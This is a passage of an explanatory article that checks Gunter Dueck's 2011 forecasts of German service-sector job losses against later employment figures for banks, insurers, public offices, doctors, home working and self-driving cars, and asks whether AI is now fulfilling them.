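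According to re:publica's report, Dueck gave the example of people who take an old factory in Berlin and declare, "Okay, that's going to be Google." They have copied only the easy part, the building. He had made a similar point to the Bundestag in 2011, warning that nobody could simply decide to build "another platform" and expect users to come.

Dueck had already told the joke about project kick-offs and geese at the end of his 2013 talk. In that version, the geese scream to drive off a fox, scream again in triumph when it leaves, and sometimes scream in triumph when there was no fox. In 2016 he advised people to do the hard work of understanding a problem instead of chattering about it.

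The idea is easier to apply to failures than to plans, because successful imitators also start by copying things they do not fully understand. Dueck's own reforms could be criticised for the same kind of copying. German schools could put two teachers in every classroom and still lack whatever makes Swedish schools work, and public offices could set up shared processing centres without the commercial pressure that made them worthwhile for banks.

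The motto of the 2019 conference was "tl;dr", short for "too long, didn't read". In an interview before his talk, Dueck told re:publica that he wanted to explain why people no longer read or watch long content. He suggested that much of it does not look interesting at first glance. People see so much marketing and nonsense that they have learned to recognise it at once and move on, which he considered an important skill. Speakers at re:publica face the same test, since everyone in the audience is holding a phone with something more interesting on it.

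People who judge quickly may also dismiss an argument that needs 600 pages. Dueck had just finished 600 pages by Kahneman, and said he could never get a contract for a book that long because publishers now think 250 pages are enough.

Dueck complained that people in politics were discussing whether Donald Trump would win a Nobel prize while the internet, schools, roads and care for the elderly were in crisis. Many people and businesses were doing well, he said, but at the expense of the infrastructure, and repairs would cost more the longer the country waited.

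## Have the forecasts held up?

Dueck did not say how many service jobs would disappear, or by when. In his Bundestag statement he put no number on "very, very many", and the written records of the 2011 talk, including Fiene's blog post, contain no figure or deadline. He came closest to a measure when he told the commission to expect administrative occupations to shrink much as farming had.

Growth elsewhere can also hide the losses. *KI verändert den Arbeitsmarkt* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a scenario from a Bertelsmann Stiftung analysis in which about 790,000 German jobs disappear within 15 years and as many new ones appear. In that scenario, forecasts of hundreds of thousands of lost jobs and of no change in total employment would both be right. Dueck expected new jobs too, so the fairest test is what happened in the industries he named.

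### Banks, insurers and public offices

The figures below are rounded and come from official statistics and industry associations.

| Germany | 2011 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Bank employees | about 650,000 | about 540,000 (2023) |
| Bank branches | about 38,000 | about 20,000 (2023) |
| Employees of insurance companies | about 215,000 | about 205,000 (2023) |
| Public-sector employees | 4.6 million | 5.4 million (2024) |
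| Practising doctors | about 342,000 | about 437,000 (2024) |
| All people in work | 41.1 million | about 46 million (2024) |

Banking fits Dueck's forecasts best. It lost about a sixth of its jobs while overall employment grew by more than a tenth. Nearly half its branches closed, whereas American banks had responded to cash machines by opening more branches.

The decline was still much slower than in farming. West German farming lost about 3.5 percent of its workers a year between 1950 and 1965. At that rate, German banks would have had about 425,000 employees in 2023. They actually lost about 1.5 percent a year.

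The internet was not the only cause. Interest rates near or below zero reduced bank profits for much of the 2010s, and many savings and cooperative banks merged. But branches kept closing after rates rose in 2022, so low rates cannot be the whole explanation. The effect of mergers is harder to separate from that of digitalisation, because a merged bank can close a branch more easily if its customers no longer use the counter.

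Insurers lost only about 5 percent of their staff, although Dueck had put them on the same list of industries undergoing "dramatic virtualisation". Travel agencies are a poor test of his forecast, because the pandemic stopped most travel in 2020 and hurt even agencies that had survived online booking.

In the public sector, the number of jobs rose by about 17 percent. Teachers, childcare workers and police officers account for part of the increase, so the total is a poor measure of clerical jobs. But public offices automated far less than Dueck thought possible. A 2017 law required federal, state and local authorities to offer their services online by the end of 2022, and they missed the deadline by a wide margin. Dueck had correctly warned that jurisdictions and federalism would get in the way, and this is also why his job forecast failed in the public sector.

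### Doctors and low-paid work

Dueck thought fewer difficult services would be left for professionals, and he used doctors as an example. Germany had over a quarter more practising doctors in 2024 than in 2011. An ageing population needs more treatment, and more doctors now work part-time. The increase shows that such causes can easily outweigh the effect of patients looking up minor symptoms, but it does not prove that patients stopped doing so.

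Zimmermann did better on this point. In 2015 he listed doctors, teachers and psychologists among the occupations with a future, and wrote that machines might wholly or partly replace telephone salespeople, cooks, packers, pilots and judges within 20 years. Readers can check that forecast in 2035 in a way they can't check "very, very many".

Dueck also expected semi-automated jobs to move into the low-wage sector. The share of German jobs in that sector, defined as those paying less than two-thirds of the median hourly wage, fell from 21 percent in 2014 to 16 percent in 2024. Germany introduced a national minimum wage in 2015 and raised it to 12 euros in October 2022, which probably explains most of the decline. Software may have put downward pressure on pay for some jobs over the same period, but the minimum wage would have offset it.

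In one respect, the labour market has changed as Dueck expected. In the Federal Employment Agency's statistics, the share of employees in jobs that typically require vocational training fell by a few percentage points in the decade after 2013, while the shares in unskilled jobs and in jobs for highly qualified experts rose. However, more young people were going to university and many immigrants started in unskilled work, so this would probably have happened to some extent without the internet.

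### Why so few people lost their work

Germany had about five million more people in work in 2024 than in 2011. Pfeiffer (2026), in *Mit KI-Magie gegen den Fachkräftemangel?*, writes that each wave of digitalisation brought bigger promises about replacing human labour, which hardly came true. During the enthusiasm for "Industry 4.0", the German label for networked factories, the media repeated claims that machines could take over half of American jobs or up to 80 percent of German manufacturing tasks. Employers now complain of a chronic shortage of skilled workers, which demographers had forecast decades in advance.

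Her criticism applies to Dueck's broad prediction, though his was less extreme than the forecasts she cites. He said that politicians would have to create new work because the market would be slow to do it, not that work would run out. Millions of additional jobs have since appeared even though the networks and industries he hoped for developed slowly, which counts against his argument. He thought poor networks were holding back new industries. In 2011, fibre-optic cable reached hardly any German homes. By 2025 it passed between two-fifths and half of them, depending on who counted, and many residents had not ordered a connection. Telemedicine, one of the industries he hoped for, also grew slowly, and electronic prescriptions became standard only in January 2024.

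The shortage of workers also makes it harder to tell why jobs disappear. IBE Ludwigshafen's *Beschäftigungseffekte der Digitalisierung und KI* (2025) treats the retirement of the baby boomers as a separate force in the labour market, alongside digital effects such as substitution, simplification and polarisation. A savings bank that cannot replace its retiring clerks may buy software to cope. The number of clerks then falls as Dueck predicted, even though the software has not displaced anyone.

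The Institute for Employment Research (IAB), the research arm of the Federal Employment Agency, estimates how much of each occupation computers could do by comparing its core tasks with the technology on the market. In 2013, 15 percent of employees worked in occupations where computers could do more than 70 percent of those tasks. By 2022 the figure was 38 percent. If employers had automated 70 percent of the work in such an occupation, demand for the rest would have had to more than triple to keep everyone employed. Demand did not grow nearly that much, yet most of these people still had jobs. Employers evidently left much of the potential unused, because the software cost too much, the law required a person, or nobody had reorganised the work.

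Dueck was mostly right about what the technology would soon be able to do, but working at IBM probably misled him about how quickly customers would use it.

### Home working, measured work and the connected house

Some of his smaller predictions did better. Dueck told the Bundestag that everyone at IBM already had their office in their laptop, and that work on the move and at home would keep increasing. He also expected the workplace to move into the cloud, so that a new company could start "in the garage" again without a network administrator. Both predictions came true. But although the technology had been ready for years, only about one in eight German employees worked from home at least some of the time in 2019. The share was about one in four after the pandemic made employers use it.

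He also expected digital work to make each person's output visible. Sebastian Klocker, the digitalisation expert of the Austrian trade union federation (ÖGB), describes much the same thing in its *Welche Jobs verändern sich durch KI?* (2026), saying that algorithms now distribute work, measure performance and set the pace or the targets.

The change in employment contracts that Dueck expected to follow is much less visible. He thought employers would pay for results instead of hours, and Zimmermann similarly forecast a new type of worker between employee and entrepreneur. But the number of self-employed people in Germany fell after 2012, and in 2022 the Federal Labour Court ruled that employers must record working hours. Dueck seems not to have considered that an employer can measure output closely and still pay by the hour.

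Home Assistant, first released in 2013, is more or less the open-source "Home Operating System". It lets people control lights, locks, cameras and heating from different manufacturers through one program that anyone may extend. Dueck was right that open source could do this but too pessimistic about industry, since Apple, Google, Amazon and others agreed in 2022 on Matter, a common standard for such devices.

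### A tenth of the cars

The most precise forecast in the statement is that a tenth as many cars would be enough if all of them were self-driving taxis.

In 2015 the International Transport Forum, a body linked to the OECD, published a simulation of Lisbon in which self-driving vehicles replaced private cars and buses. If passengers shared rides and the metro kept running, the city needed about a tenth of its cars, as Dueck had estimated. If people rode one party at a time and there was no metro, it needed more than a fifth. Total distance driven rose by 6 percent in the first case and by 89 percent in the second, partly because empty cars drove to their next passengers. Dueck's estimate is therefore possible, but only if strangers are willing to share a car.

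His conclusion that this might eliminate millions of jobs is weaker, because the car industry depends on how many cars people buy each year, not on how many exist. Suppose a car lasts 200,000 kilometres. A private car driven 13,000 kilometres a year lasts about 15 years, while a taxi driven ten times as far each year wears out in a year and a half. With a tenth as many cars, each replaced ten times as often, factories would have as much work as before. Sales would fall only if taxis lasted for more kilometres or people shared rides. Drivers, car parks and garages would be at greater risk than car factories.

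Dueck was also far too early. He wrote that luxury models from BMW, Daimler and Audi would soon have, or already had, distance sensors so good that under computer control the cars could never hit anything, even if a suicidal driver floored the accelerator. No carmaker has achieved that. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, and Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021. Yet the number of cars Germans own rose from 42 million in 2011 to about 49 million at the start of 2025.

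### Later verdicts

Few people seem to have checked Dueck's 2011 predictions. The clearest assessment is his own complaint in 2013 that nothing had changed, but it was more about politics and schools than about jobs, and it came too early to be much of a test.

His later views on AI are just as thinly documented. The speakers' agency A-Speakers quotes a client at IBM Germany who praised a lecture in which Dueck gave his view of AI and of Germany's position. The testimonial gives no details, so it shows only that he has lectured on the subject, not whether he regards AI as the fulfilment of his forecast.

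### Is AI doing what he expected of the internet?

There are good reasons to think it might. In 2011 a customer with a simple legal question had to find the right page and understand it. A chatbot can answer the question as the customer puts it and then draft the letter. It can also do much of the office work that ordinary software could not, because nobody has to write down the rules first. Klocker of the ÖGB expects that in ten years people will talk about AI as they now talk about the internet, as infrastructure in a great many work processes. He sees office, administrative and knowledge work as the most affected. His view is close to Dueck's idea of the internet as an operating system, although he expects the mix of tasks within occupations to change more often than occupations disappear.

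According to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *3 Jahre ChatGPT*, Germany has more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any other European country, but its companies still experiment with the technology more than they use it strategically. So the delay that spoiled Dueck's forecast for the internet may be happening again with AI.

The strongest evidence of an effect on jobs concerns young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in "No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...", compared young American workers by how exposed their jobs are to AI. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. This does not mean that 19 percent of these jobs disappeared, because the same gap would open if employment in the exposed jobs stayed flat while employment of the comparison group grew by 23 percent.

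"Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people" (Banque de France, October 2026) reports that since late 2022, hiring of young people on permanent contracts in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen. Employers appear to be hiring fewer beginners while keeping their existing staff.

There is less evidence for Germany. In *Derzeit tappen viele Organisationen in die Effizienzfalle* (Merten 2026), an interview for the newspaper Handelsblatt, the organisational researcher Hans Rusinek discusses companies that would rather invest in AI than in junior posts. AI can increasingly look up figures, prepare presentations and write minutes, which beginners used to do. This is one researcher's opinion, and a weak economy also makes companies hire fewer graduates. The American figure cannot simply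 be applied to Germany either. Fraunhofer IAO, an applied research institute, warns that the two labour markets are hardly comparable and advises caution with any study that claims to know clearly how AI will change employment.

These findings fit Dueck's reasoning better than they fit his forecast. He expected the easy part of service work to separate from the hard part, and in many firms juniors do the easy part, so his reasoning might have led him to look at the youngest staff first. Instead, he predicted losses among mid-level employees, such as mid-career bank advisers, but they are largely the people employers are keeping.

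AI also threatens people whom Dueck counted among the winners. He expected some of the new jobs to appear in businesses such as cloud computing, which automated other people's services. The Swiss newspaper SonntagsZeitung reports that the KOF institute in Zurich found rising unemployment among programmers, software developers and systems analysts. The newspaper contrasts this with a study by the AI company Anthropic, which found only a slight slowdown in the hiring of young workers. Fiedler, too, writes that the previous winners and losers of digitalisation could change places.

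Companies' explanations for job cuts deserve some suspicion. The German trade union federation, DGB (2026), argues that managers can hide their own failures by blaming job cuts on AI, because a firm that has introduced AI looks innovative. It adds that many people who forecast the end of work stand to profit from the disruption. The union has its own interests, but researchers can check the claim by comparing firms that use AI with similar firms that do not. Until they have done that for Germany, it is more cautious to agree with Clemens Fuest, president of the ifo economic research institute, who told the regional paper Hallo Wochenende that there was "considerable uncertainty" about whether AI would raise or lower the demand for labour.

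If employers do stop hiring beginners, it is unclear where the experts in Dueck's plan would come from, a problem that hardly mattered in 2011. He wanted Germany to make its living from difficult services provided by experts, but most experts learned their trade on easy cases. A lawyer who has never drafted a routine contract will find it harder to judge an unusual one. Klocker worries that beginners could lose the jobs where they gain experience, and Rusinek wants companies to redesign entry-level jobs so that newcomers think along with their colleagues instead of preparing material for them. That would take up experienced employees' time, and a firm that trains a beginner for three years may then lose her to a competitor.
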